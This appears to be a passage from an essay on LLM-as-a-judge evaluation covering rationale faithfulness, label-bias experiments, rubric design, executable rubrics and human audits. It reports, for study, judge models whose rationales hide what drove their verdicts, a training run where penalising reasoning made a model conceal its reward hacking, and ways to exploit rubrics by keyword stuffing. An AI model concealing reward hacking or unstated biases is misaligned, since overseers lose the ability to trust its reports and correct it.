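Both versions of Evalet showed people a judge model's output, so the study compared itemised verdicts with overall ones and didn't test a deterministic metric. Neither did the experiments on apartments, law school questions or AI advice. Published experiments on how people use deterministic evaluation scores seem to be very scarce, so the claim that such scores lead to better-placed trust remains mostly untested. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same outputs, one with itemised metric scores and the other with a judge model's verdicts and rationales. They would plant the same number of wrong scores in each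 set, then count how many each group caught and how many correct scores it rejected.

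## Whether a judge model's explanation shows why it decided

Premise 3 of the argument is that a judge model's verdict doesn't provide reasons to trust it, even when the model writes a rationale. Rationales can help readers make better decisions, but this doesn't show whether the stated reasons led to the verdict.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what produced the decision. Suppose a judge model picks the longer of two answers because of its length, but gives the explanation that the answer "covers the topic more thoroughly". This is plausible, and may even be true of the answer, but it isn't faithful. An explanation that cited length would have been faithful, but most evaluators would then have rejected the verdict.

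Each token a judge model writes can depend only on what came before it, so if the prompt puts the verdict before the reasons, the written reasons can't have produced the verdict. If the reasons come first, they can affect the verdict, but a factor missing from them may have affected both.

Researchers test rationales by experiment. They give the judge two answers along with information that shouldn't matter, such as a false note that one answer dates from 1950 and the other from 2025. Then they swap the notes, leave the answers unchanged, and run the judge again. A single changed verdict is weak evidence, because a judge model can give different verdicts in identical runs. But if, over many pairs, the judge tends to choose whichever answer has the later date, the date is affecting its verdicts. The researchers then check whether the rationales mention the date.

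This test can catch an unfaithful explanation, but passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a judge that ignores dates may still favour long answers. A judge may also use information that its explanation doesn't mention. *Context Over Content* (2026) studies whether judges become more lenient when the prompt describes the consequences of their verdicts. It searches DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for references to those consequences and treats the count as a lower bound on how often the model considers them, because the model could do so without writing about them.

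### False labels for date, origin and education

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran the test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and the second had the 1950 label, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini's figures were 58% and 42%. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its rationales.

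A larger study followed in February 2026. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judge models on 100 pairs from each of the same two datasets, with false labels for the date of a text, its origin (a person, a language model or an unknown source) and its author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. These are some of the results for dates:

| Judge model | Texts | Shift towards the 2025 label | Rationales mentioning the date |
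|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual answers | 37 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 points | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |

The paper's text describes the shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap places, but the table gives the difference between two selection rates. GPT-4o's shift of 30 points is 72 minus 42, so at least 30 of its 100 verdicts must have changed, and more if some moved towards the older label. If 35 verdicts moved one way and 5 the other, the table would still show 30. The large shifts may therefore understate how often the label mattered. Small shifts, such as those for gender, which ranged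 from −6 to +4, could mean that the label had no effect or that its effects on different pairs cancelled out.

Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned dates most often, in 57% of cases on factual answers. This percentage includes rationales for pairs on which the model would have chosen the same answer with either label, so it doesn't show that the rationales mentioned the date when it changed the choice. On stories, the mentions almost disappeared while the shift stayed about the same, so a judge's rationales may mention an influence on one task but omit it on another.

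Other labels had even larger effects. Qwen's choices shifted by 74 points towards the story with an "educated" author, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 65 points towards that story, and 1.5% of its rationales mentioned education. Gemma's choices shifted by 45 points towards stories labelled as written by a person rather than a language model, and 1.5% of its rationales mentioned the story's origin.

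Judges also mentioned labels that had no visible effect. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual answers, almost as often as the date, yet the ethnicity label shifted its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who relied on the rationales would conclude that ethnicity and date affected Qwen's choices about equally. They would also find no sign of a problem with dates in GPT-4o.

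The date of a factual answer may be relevant. Medical advice from 1950 is probably out of date, and a judge might reasonably allow for that. But this doesn't explain why Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story followed the date so closely, and where there was a good reason to consider the date, the rationale could have included it.

The prompt is a better reason for caution, because it instructed the judge to consider correctness and clarity and to give only a brief explanation after the verdict. A judge with more room to explain, or one not told to consider correctness and clarity, might have mentioned the labels more often. The zeros in the table apply to short reasons written after the verdict.

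Asking the model afterwards why it made its decision may not help much. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted made-up reasons into the private reasoning of three models, which changed their answers. The models' explanations seldom mentioned the inserted reason when it was objectionable.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

A judge's reasons can also change when its verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied this with five small open models, which compared two summaries of the same document under five conditions:

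- **Blind:** the judge saw no labels.
- **Truth:** one label attributed summary A to a language model, and the other attributed summary B to an older kind of program that copies out key sentences.
- **Flip:** the two labels changed places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries had official-looking badges that meant nothing.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels, then saw the original ones and could revise it.

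In most of the experiments, a single language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "Truth" labels were wrong about B. Using paraphrases makes the test cleaner, because there was almost no difference in quality between the summaries. Two people each compared 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

To measure how much an explanation changed, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict under Blind and Flip. They converted each of the two explanations into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The drift is then

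δ = (1 − cosine)/2

so it runs from 0 to 1. They report average drifts of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations.

These numbers seem too high. A drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would be very strange for two explanations that defend the same verdict on the same texts. The value 0.75 would make more sense as the paper's second measure, the share of explanations whose drift exceeds a threshold. In another experiment, which padded one summary with redundant text, the drift for ordinary verdicts was 0.14 to 0.18. This corresponds to cosines of 0.72 to 0.64, about what one would expect from explanations that overlap but differ in wording or emphasis.

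Even a believable drift wouldn't show that the label shaped the explanation, because almost any change to a prompt can change how a model words its reply. Tapwal and colleagues also measured how often explanations leaned towards the language the label would suggest, and the highest rate was about 43%, for Mistral 7B. Since the scorer sorts most explanations towards one label or the other, a rate below half is weak evidence unless explanations written without labels lean that way less often.

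Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, looked for changes in reasons without changing the prompt at all. Four judge models checked 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no questions, 90 times each at temperature 0. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each one, such as a number or a quotation, grouped matching evidence together, and calculated what share of the runs fell into the largest group:

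| Question about the text | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Does the review have 200 words or fewer? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the headline feel like a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review use the required phrase about growth? | 99% |

On the first question, a judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and answer yes both times, though at least one count must be wrong. Shergadwala interprets this as judges inventing numbers to justify a verdict they have already reached. That is possible, but the reply format put the justification before the answer, and both counts are under the limit. A judge could have made a rough estimate and based its answer on that.

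The 35% is less worrying. A judge might cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on another to show that a statement was action-oriented. Both words could be in the text and could have contributed to the verdict, so a change in the cited reason doesn't necessarily make the explanation unfaithful. GPT-4o left out the date every time, which shows that an explanation can also be consistent but unfaithful.

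### Writing down the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't give a verdict at this stage or change the notes later. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the totals determine the ranking.

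The next table shows how this affected one of the judges, Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,000 pairs. The judge could declare a tie in either format, but never did when it gave its verdict directly.

| Condition | Direct verdict: A / B | Evidence first: tie / A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 / 460 | 937 / 34 / 29 |
| Truth | 1,000 / 0 | 925 / 39 / 36 |
| Flip | 800 / 200 | 923 / 39 / 38 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 | 928 / 39 / 33 |

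Gemma's direct verdicts were split almost evenly without labels, but it chose A every time when the "Truth" labels were added. Meaningless badges had nearly the same effect. When Gemma wrote down the evidence first, the labels made almost no difference. In the Reveal-After condition, the five judges revised 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts, but only 5% to 22% of the verdicts they reached after writing down the evidence.

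The Flip results are hard to interpret because the paper reports them inconsistently. The counts above show Gemma moving towards A, but a table of shifts for the same condition shows it moving 24 points towards B. The directions also conflict for the other four judges. The Truth and Placebo results match across the tables, apart from small differences and one large mismatch for Qwen2.5 7B.

Merely asking the judge to consider the same four criteria gave its answer a structure but did not stop the label from affecting it. With that instruction, Gemma declared 840 ties under Blind but only 215 under Truth, where it chose A 680 times.

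Evidence-first judging looks promising, but nearly identical summaries are an easy case for it. A judge that calls almost everything a tie is hard to sway with a label, and these pairs don't test whether it would still identify a better summary. The judges also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

If an evaluator already knows that a label is irrelevant, deleting the label is simpler. The method would be more valuable against features that nobody can delete, such as length. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one of the summaries, direct verdicts shifted towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, compared with at most 2 points when the judge wrote down the evidence first.

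Other research suggests that putting the verdict first is sometimes better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two judge models check medical and scientific answers against written criteria. Measured against the majority vote of three stronger models, verdicts followed by a critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base a wrong verdict on it. The critiques in this study were free-form, without the locked quotations of Proof-Before-Preference, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

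A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, also assessed consistency, meaning whether the critique supports the verdict. In seven of the eight settings, consistency was higher when the critique came after the verdict, even though a critique in that position can't have produced the verdict. This makes sense because the model can fit its critique to a verdict it has already given. An auditor who checks only whether the reasons support the verdict could therefore prefer explanations that played no part in producing it.

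A judge model may not follow the evidence it lists, even when it lists that evidence before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked judge models to list the evidence for and against a claim and then give a verdict, with the option of not taking a side. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 claims, and for 18 of these it had listed evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 23 of 33 cases. The proportion was lower for two open models, at 27 of 58 and 13 of 37.

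A one-sided verdict can be right despite some evidence against it, because that evidence may be weak. The list of evidence doesn't record how much each item counted, so a reader can't tell whether the judge weighed the opposing evidence or ignored it. But the reader can see that the opposing evidence exists and ask why it didn't change the verdict.

### Newer judge models

Most of the judge models in the label experiments are now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a study of 2026 models that measures both the effect of a label and how often the rationale mentions it. The existing results therefore don't establish whether current models leave the label out of their rationales as often.

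The evidence is better on whether irrelevant features still affect judge models' verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026 and found that position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, had almost disappeared. The judges also resisted hints about what most people preferred. But answer length still biased all five, and emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected verdicts. The study doesn't report whether the judges' rationales mentioned these influences.

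Researchers can sometimes find out what a verdict depended on without reading the judge's explanation. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four judge models checked whether documents were up to date. When they also received an incomplete record, they missed some problems they had caught from the texts alone. Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these problems again when they were warned that the record was incomplete, or when it was presented as less authoritative. Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed, though this result wasn't statistically significant.

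For these three judges, false alarms also returned to about the same level as with the texts alone. This suggests that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing both for each item. This inference rests on the pattern of right and wrong verdicts, so it would hold even if every rationale described weighing both. However, the test used only 24 pairs and one wording of each warning.

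Trying to solve this problem by training a judge to write better rationales could go wrong, as a finding from Google shows. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

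During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

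The model in that run was solving tasks, not judging answers, and it wasn't a production model, but the same thing could plausibly happen to a judge. If developers penalise rationales that mention an author's education, the judge may learn to leave education out of the rationale while still favouring educated authors. Its rationales would look better, but the evaluator would lose a sign of the bias. It would be safer to reward the judge for giving the same verdict when the labels are swapped, since that directly targets their influence on the verdict.

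### Reading a rationale as a claim about the text

A defender of judge models can accept all these results and still find rationales useful as claims about the text, even if they don't report what happened inside the model. If a judge writes that an answer confuses the Moon's phases with lunar eclipses, a reader can check whether it does. Whether the criticism is correct doesn't depend on what produced the verdict, just as the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how someone thought of it.

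This reply works for every error that the judge states clearly enough for someone to check. A program can count the words in a performance review and show that neither 185 nor 192 is right. Anyone with the agent's log could refute the judge's praise for thorough searching in the GroundEval example. A developer who wants to improve an answer about the Moon can correct the mistake whether or not it was the real reason for a low score.

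The reply works less well when the question is whether the verdict was fair. Suppose two answers explain how vaccines work, and answer A is easier to read while answer B is more complete. The judge chooses A and praises its clarity when A has the 2025 label, but chooses B and praises its completeness when B has that label. Both rationales are true, so checking either one against the answers will reveal no mistake. The label determined which rationale the judge gave, and a reader can notice this only by seeing both verdicts.

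Careful reading can't solve this, because the rationale contains nothing false. In *The Silent Judge*, a reader could have confirmed every statement in GPT-4o's rationales and still not learned that the date had shifted its choices by 30 points. Swapping the labels revealed the shift without anyone reading a rationale. So premise 3 is right that a rationale doesn't show that the verdict rests on the reasons it gives, but it is too strong if it means that a rationale never gives a reader reason to accept a verdict.

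Swapping labels can reveal only the influences that researchers think to test. With a traceable metric, the list of influences is complete. In the battery example, the six weighted differences account for the whole gap between the two proposals. But a judge model that gives an answer 7 out of 10 and lists three faults may also have taken off a point because the answer was short, which it didn't list.

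## Rubrics: how far written criteria make a judge checkable

An evaluator can rule out some of these unlisted deductions by not letting the judge model choose the total. The judge answers narrower questions about the output, and a program combines its answers into a score. How much this helps depends on what the rubric still leaves to the judge:

| Form of the rubric | What a program can replay | What remains a model's opinion |
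|---|---|---|
| A general instruction | Nothing | The whole score |
| Yes-or-no criteria with points | The sum | Whether the output meets each criterion |
| Criteria with quotations | The sum, and whether each quotation is in the text | Whether the quotation supports the verdict |
| Criteria combined by a graph of rules | Every step after the verdicts, including caps | Each verdict, and the graph if a model wrote it |
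| Program code | The whole score | Nothing during scoring, though a model may have written the code |

### A general instruction

Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days to return electronics, and its chatbot tells someone they have 60. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show what can go wrong when a rubric's only criteria are that answers be helpful, factual and clear. The judge may give the chatbot a high score because the answer reads well. Even with the rubric in front of them, readers can't tell from a score of 9 whether the judge noticed the false return period.

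A longer rubric doesn't make a judge easier to check if the judge reads the whole list and returns a single verdict. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which a language model had written criteria for comparing pairs of answers, usually at least seven per pair. They deleted one to three criteria at random and retrained a judge on the rest. Its accuracy stayed at or above 95.23%, compared with 95.65% with the full list, so many of the criteria were probably redundant. Someone who sees seven criteria next to a verdict might assume that all seven contributed to it, but the verdict doesn't show whether they did.

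### Points for yes-or-no criteria

A more checkable method is to ask the judge about each criterion separately and let a program add up the points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls such criteria "atomic" because the judge decides whether the output meets each one, not how well. The usual formula is

E = Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ max(pᵢ, 0)

Here pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, negative if the criterion describes a fault. The verdict vᵢ is 1 if the judge decides the output meets the criterion and 0 if not. The program divides by the sum of the positive points, so an output with every merit and no faults scores 1.

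Suppose a user has strep throat, mentions a penicillin allergy, and asks what a doctor is likely to prescribe. The chatbot's answer includes this sentence: "Doctors usually prescribe amoxicillin, or azithromycin if you're allergic." Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. A rubric might score the answer like this:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable antibiotic that isn't a penicillin | +5 | Met | +5 |
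| Explains when to seek urgent care | +3 | Met | +3 |
| Explains why to finish the course | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests a penicillin without an adequate warning | −6 | Disputed | 0 or −6 |

The positive points add up to 10. The score is 8/10, or 0.8, if the judge decides that the warning was adequate, and 2/10, or 0.2, if not. One judge could accept "if you're allergic" as a warning. Another could object that the user had already reported an allergy, so the answer should have ruled out amoxicillin.

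Anyone can trace the difference of 0.6 to the last criterion and redo the sum with either verdict, but this doesn't show whether the warning was adequate. The chatbot's developers are still better off than with an unexplained 2 out of 10, because they know which verdict to contest.

### Criteria backed by quotations

The next step is to make the judge quote the passages it relies on. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called RULERS. A language model first turns a human rubric into a checklist, with 20 items in the paper's experiments. A program then saves the checklist and computes its hash, so anyone can confirm every text was judged on the same items.

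The judge receives each text as a list of numbered sentences. It rates every item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes supporting passages. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence the judge cited.

The program also computes a score for each trait, such as organisation. If the five items for organisation get 2, 1, 2, 0 and 1, they total 6 of 10 possible points, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. Finally, RULERS uses a statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people had already scored, to adjust the scores to match how people use the scale. Once fitted, the model is a fixed formula, but it includes squares and products of the trait scores, so few people could predict its result by hand.

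The quotation check catches quotations that the judge invented, but not real ones that fail to support the rating. A judge could quote an essay's opening claim as proof that the argument is well developed, and the program would accept it. The prompt also requires a set number of quotations per trait, not per item, so some ratings may have no quotation of their own.

Many qualities can't be judged from one sentence. When Hong and colleagues converted a rubric for student essays, a single sentence could support only 6 of the 20 items on average. Another 7 needed a paragraph, and 7 concerned qualities of the whole essay, such as tone or flow. If no passage can justify a rating, RULERS lowers its confidence or refers the case to a person.

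RULERS agreed with human scores much more closely than a judge that simply read the rubric and gave a grade. With GPT-4o-mini judging 7,421 essays, agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Applying RULERS's final grade adjustment to the simple judge raised its agreement to 0.54, so the adjustment explains only part of the gain. Results on summaries were weaker, and a plain checklist did better than RULERS with both Llama models tested.

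The quotations seem to have contributed little to accuracy. Removing them lowered agreement on the essays from 0.71 to 0.68, with a standard error of 0.04, and the drops on the other three datasets were also small. The quotations are mainly useful because a person who doubts a rating can go straight to the passage and see whether it supports the rating.

### Criteria combined by a graph of rules

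A weighted sum lets an answer's strengths make up for a serious fault. In the strep throat example, the answer would still earn points for explaining why to finish the course, even if the judge had decided that its advice on amoxicillin was dangerous. An evaluator may prefer a rule that no unsafe answer can score above 2 out of 5.

A judge model whose prompt includes a rule such as "cap the score at 2 if the answer is unsafe" may fail to apply it or apply it too early. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu et al., 2026) therefore leaves the rules to a program. The judge rates each criterion, and the program passes the ratings through a fixed graph of operations. Suppose the judge rates an answer 5 for factuality and 4 for completeness, and marks it as unsafe. The program averages the two ratings to get 4.5, then applies the cap and returns 2. If safety were instead rated 1 and averaged with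 the other two ratings, without a cap, the score would be 3.3.

The program records the inputs and result of every operation, so anyone can replay the calculation from the judge's ratings. But the ratings are still a model's judgments, and so is the graph, which a language model writes anew for each item before seeing the answers. Another program rejects graphs with loops or missing inputs, but no person checks whether the graph matches the rubric, so a well-formed graph that puts the cap in the wrong place could still go into use.

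Chen and colleagues tested how much the combining step matters by also combining the same ratings with a plain weighted sum. The graphs produced more exact matches with the reference scores on all four datasets, by 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points, though on two of them the weighted sum was more often within one point of the reference. Even at best, only about half of the final scores matched exactly.

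The choice of judge model also mattered. On one dataset, the graphs did slightly worse than an ordinary rubric prompt when GLM-4.7 was the judge, with 36.1% exact matches against 37.1%. Fixed rules ensure that the program combines the ratings as the graph specifies, but they can't correct a bad rating.

### Criteria turned into program code

The last step is to remove the judge. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had three frontier models turn each written criterion into a Python function. The functions then scored every answer without any model. Some versions could also call standard language-processing tools, for instance to measure readability or detect negation.

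Each test item consisted of a better and a worse answer to the same question. The table shows how often each method gave the better answer a higher score:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Best code | GPT-5.5 judging directly | 30B judge with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 255 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| HelpSteer (general help) | 300 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

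The code did surprisingly well on arguments, although it beat GPT-5.5 by only one pair. On HealthBench, it was barely better than chance. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, but this experiment replaced them with five general ones, such as accuracy and completeness. It would be hard for any program to check the accuracy of medical advice using only a one-sentence definition of accuracy.

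The scores in the "best code" column are also too favorable, because each comes from the best of nine versions, chosen after the results were known. A different version won on each benchmark. The one that scored 0.91 on ArgQuality, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.42 on HealthBench. An evaluator who had to choose a version in advance could easily have got much lower scores than those in the table.

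Speed is a clearer advantage. The fastest version averaged 0.0088 seconds per comparison, 192 times as fast as the judge with the rubric, which averaged 1.688 seconds. The version that won on ArgQuality was only 13 times as fast, because it used slower tools.

The judge in that comparison was an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and other judges gave very different results with the same rubric. On ArgQuality, a smaller Qwen3 model scored 0.65 when it answered yes or no to each criterion and 0.90 when it rated each one from 1 to 10. The yes-or-no answers produced 17 ties among the 94 pairs, which counted as failures. So part of the code's advantage over the rubric judge may come from scoring on a finer scale.

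Dhole and colleagues print some of the generated code, so readers can look for mistakes. The team itself found one in a function that scores the accuracy of medical answers. The function's stated maximum is 20 points, but its parts add up to only 19.

A function for scoring arguments has a more serious fault. It gives 2 of its 10 points for a clear conclusion, which it detects by searching for words such as "therefore" and "so". But it also matches those letters inside other words, so "also", "some" and "person" all count. A programmer could fix this in a minute by editing the code, but a judge model that favours long answers has no single line to correct.

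However, Dhole and colleagues did not test whether people find such code easy to understand, and they expect more expressive programs to be harder to inspect. A doctor could easily dispute the warning about amoxicillin in a written rubric, but she might not notice a faulty search for the word "so" in code.

### How much the wording matters

As long as a judge interprets the criteria, their phrasing can affect the score. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this by having the judge assess each of 880 items under two instructions that mean the same thing. If the verdict changes, the judge is partly measuring the phrasing. Evaluators also need to run each instruction more than once to separate this effect from the judge's ordinary variation between runs.

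Good average agreement with people can hide changes in individual scores. When Hong and colleagues reworded and reordered their rubrics, RULERS agreed with human scores about as well as before, but some essays' scores could have risen and others fallen without affecting the overall figure.

Roy and colleagues tested whether the wording of individual criteria affects a judge's scores. They compared six methods of producing general-purpose rubrics and wrote five paraphrases of each criterion. A judge then scored the same 500 pairs of answers under every paraphrase. If wording made no difference, the correlation between the results would be 1, apart from random variation in the judge. The average correlations for the six methods ranged from 0.37 to 0.70.

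A judge may also keep its verdict when the meaning of a criterion changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria from HealthBench and had a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, grade the same answers again. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

The judge's verdict did not have to change every time a criterion was reversed, although they argue that it should have. An answer that never mentions urgent care fails both "recommends urgent care" and "advises against urgent care". Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check.

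A second test avoids the first of these problems. It kept the criterion fixed and showed the judge one answer written to meet it and one written to violate it. The judge gave the expected verdicts on only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but the result is still poor. Bagaria and colleagues tested only this judge, and stronger ones could do much better.

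Adding detail to a criterion helps in some ways. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that examples and extra context increased agreement between judge models and people, while more complicated rubrics tended to reduce it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to the prompt but only slightly better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

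Human raters sometimes apply criteria that nobody wrote down. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges applied a correctness criterion that required an answer to include all pertinent facts and contain no errors, and their agreement with the human scores was only 0.16 to 0.30. The human scores for correctness correlated at 0.94 with those for helpfulness, so the raters seem to have rewarded much the same thing under both names. A judge that followed the written criterion faithfully would look inaccurate when measured against these scores. Rewriting the criterion to match the human scores would improve agreement, but the result would no longer measure correctness.

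### Meeting the wording but not the purpose

A criterion can have a stable meaning and still reward the wrong answers. PReMISE audits rubrics for this problem. It also checks whether judges apply each criterion consistently, whether the rubric captures what people prefer, and whether each criterion is well formed, which includes covering a single behaviour and being concrete enough to apply.

To test whether a rubric is easy to exploit, one model writes answers that should score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A judge scores them, and another model decides whether the high-scoring answers are exploits. For the six rubric methods, 30% to 52% of the attempts succeeded. These were deliberate attacks, so ordinary answers would presumably exploit a criterion much less often.

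The percentages are also uncertain because a model did the final check. Human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the exploits it identified, and it may have missed others.

Roy and colleagues then tried to repair the criteria by specifying when they apply, limiting the score for certain faults, or listing things the judge should not reward. For their own rubrics, this cut the exploits' success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and hardly changed how well the judges agreed. When they chose edits only to reduce exploits, without protecting agreement, the rate fell to about 30%, but the judges agreed somewhat less.

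Agreement between judges doesn't protect a rubric against exploits, because all the judges can accept the same bad answer if a criterion's wording permits it. One method produced a rubric on which three judges agreed very well (0.81, where 1 is perfect), yet 69% of the attacks on it succeeded.

Roy and colleagues suggest that their original rubrics were easier to exploit than some vaguer ones because specific criteria give an attacker a precise target. This is plausible, but their results only partly support it, since the method with the highest success rate, 52%, produced only a few very general principles.

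When the criteria are program code, anyone can read exactly what earns marks. Someone who read the function for scoring arguments could write a 40-word paragraph that repeats words from the question and includes "because", "therefore", "evidence" and "however", and it could get full marks without making an argument. Dhole and colleagues recognise this danger, especially if developers use such scores to train models, but did not test it.

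### Exact criteria miss valid answers

An evaluator could end the dispute about amoxicillin by replacing "an adequate warning" with an exact rule, such as that the answer must contain the words "do not take amoxicillin". A program could check this and would give the same result every time. But it would fail an answer that told the user to "avoid everything in the penicillin family", which is better advice. The evaluator could add that phrase and others, but no list will cover every good way to warn a patient.

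The generated code for medical accuracy has an extreme form of this problem. It deducts points for contradictions, which it detects by searching for pairs of opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous". "Paracetamol is safe at this dose but dangerous above it" is accurate and useful, but it loses 1.5 points. Another pair is "should" and "should not". Since any answer containing "should not" also contains "should", "you should not take amoxicillin" counts as a contradiction too. If the answer adds that the drug is "not recommended", it matches a second pair and loses 4 points in total.

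This code is from the version that scored 0.42 on HealthBench. Physicians wrote the better answers in that test, and medical advice normally includes warnings, so the rule may have penalised the better answers more often than the worse ones.

Dhole and colleagues suggest matching the precision of a check to the task. Exact checks make sense for a particular drug or symptom, where a small omission can be dangerous and there are few ways to name it. They make less sense for open-ended writing. In the strep throat rubric, a program could check for a suitable antibiotic from a fixed list, while a judge model decides whether the warning was adequate. The evaluator would then have to defend only the judge's verdict on the warning, though that verdict would still be worth 0.6 of the score.

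## Human audit: checking a judge against people

When a judge model decides a question such as whether the warning about amoxicillin was adequate, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge gets such questions wrong. Evaluators usually find out through a human audit, in which people grade some of the same answers.

### How to run an audit

The evaluator first draws a random sample of the answers that the judge has to grade. A sample of easy answers, or of answers from an older system, could make the judge look more accurate than it is.

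People then label each answer using the same rubric as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. If they saw the verdicts, they might copy them, which would inflate the judge's measured accuracy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted towards a language model's suggestions on an ambiguous task. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), reviewers worked from identical packets that also hid which system had written each answer.

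The evaluator compares the human labels with the judge's verdicts to measure the judge's errors, then uses those errors to correct the judge's scores on unlabelled answers.

The audit applies only to the judge it tested. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the combination of the model, the prompt format, the rubric, the sampling settings, the program that reads the verdicts and the serving software, so changing any of them creates a new judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared old and new versions of judge models on proposals and code reviews, and found that the effect of changing versions differed in size and direction between the two kinds of text. An evaluator who replaces a judge can run the new one on the answers people have already labelled, but a new task needs new labels.

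### An audit of 200 answers

Suppose people and a judge model have each passed or failed the same 200 answers:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

They agree on 160 answers, or 80%, but some of that agreement could be luck. People passed 60% of the answers and the judge passed 70%. If both had handed out passes at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

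κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all answers belong in one category. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people recorded whether each step of a legal argument was present. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14. If every rater answers yes about 98% of the time, chance alone produces about 96% agreement, which leaves little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures.

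Neither agreement nor kappa shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. Both would be the same if the 30 and the 10 in the table changed places. Two other numbers separate the mistakes:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good answers that the judge passes: 110/120, or 0.917.
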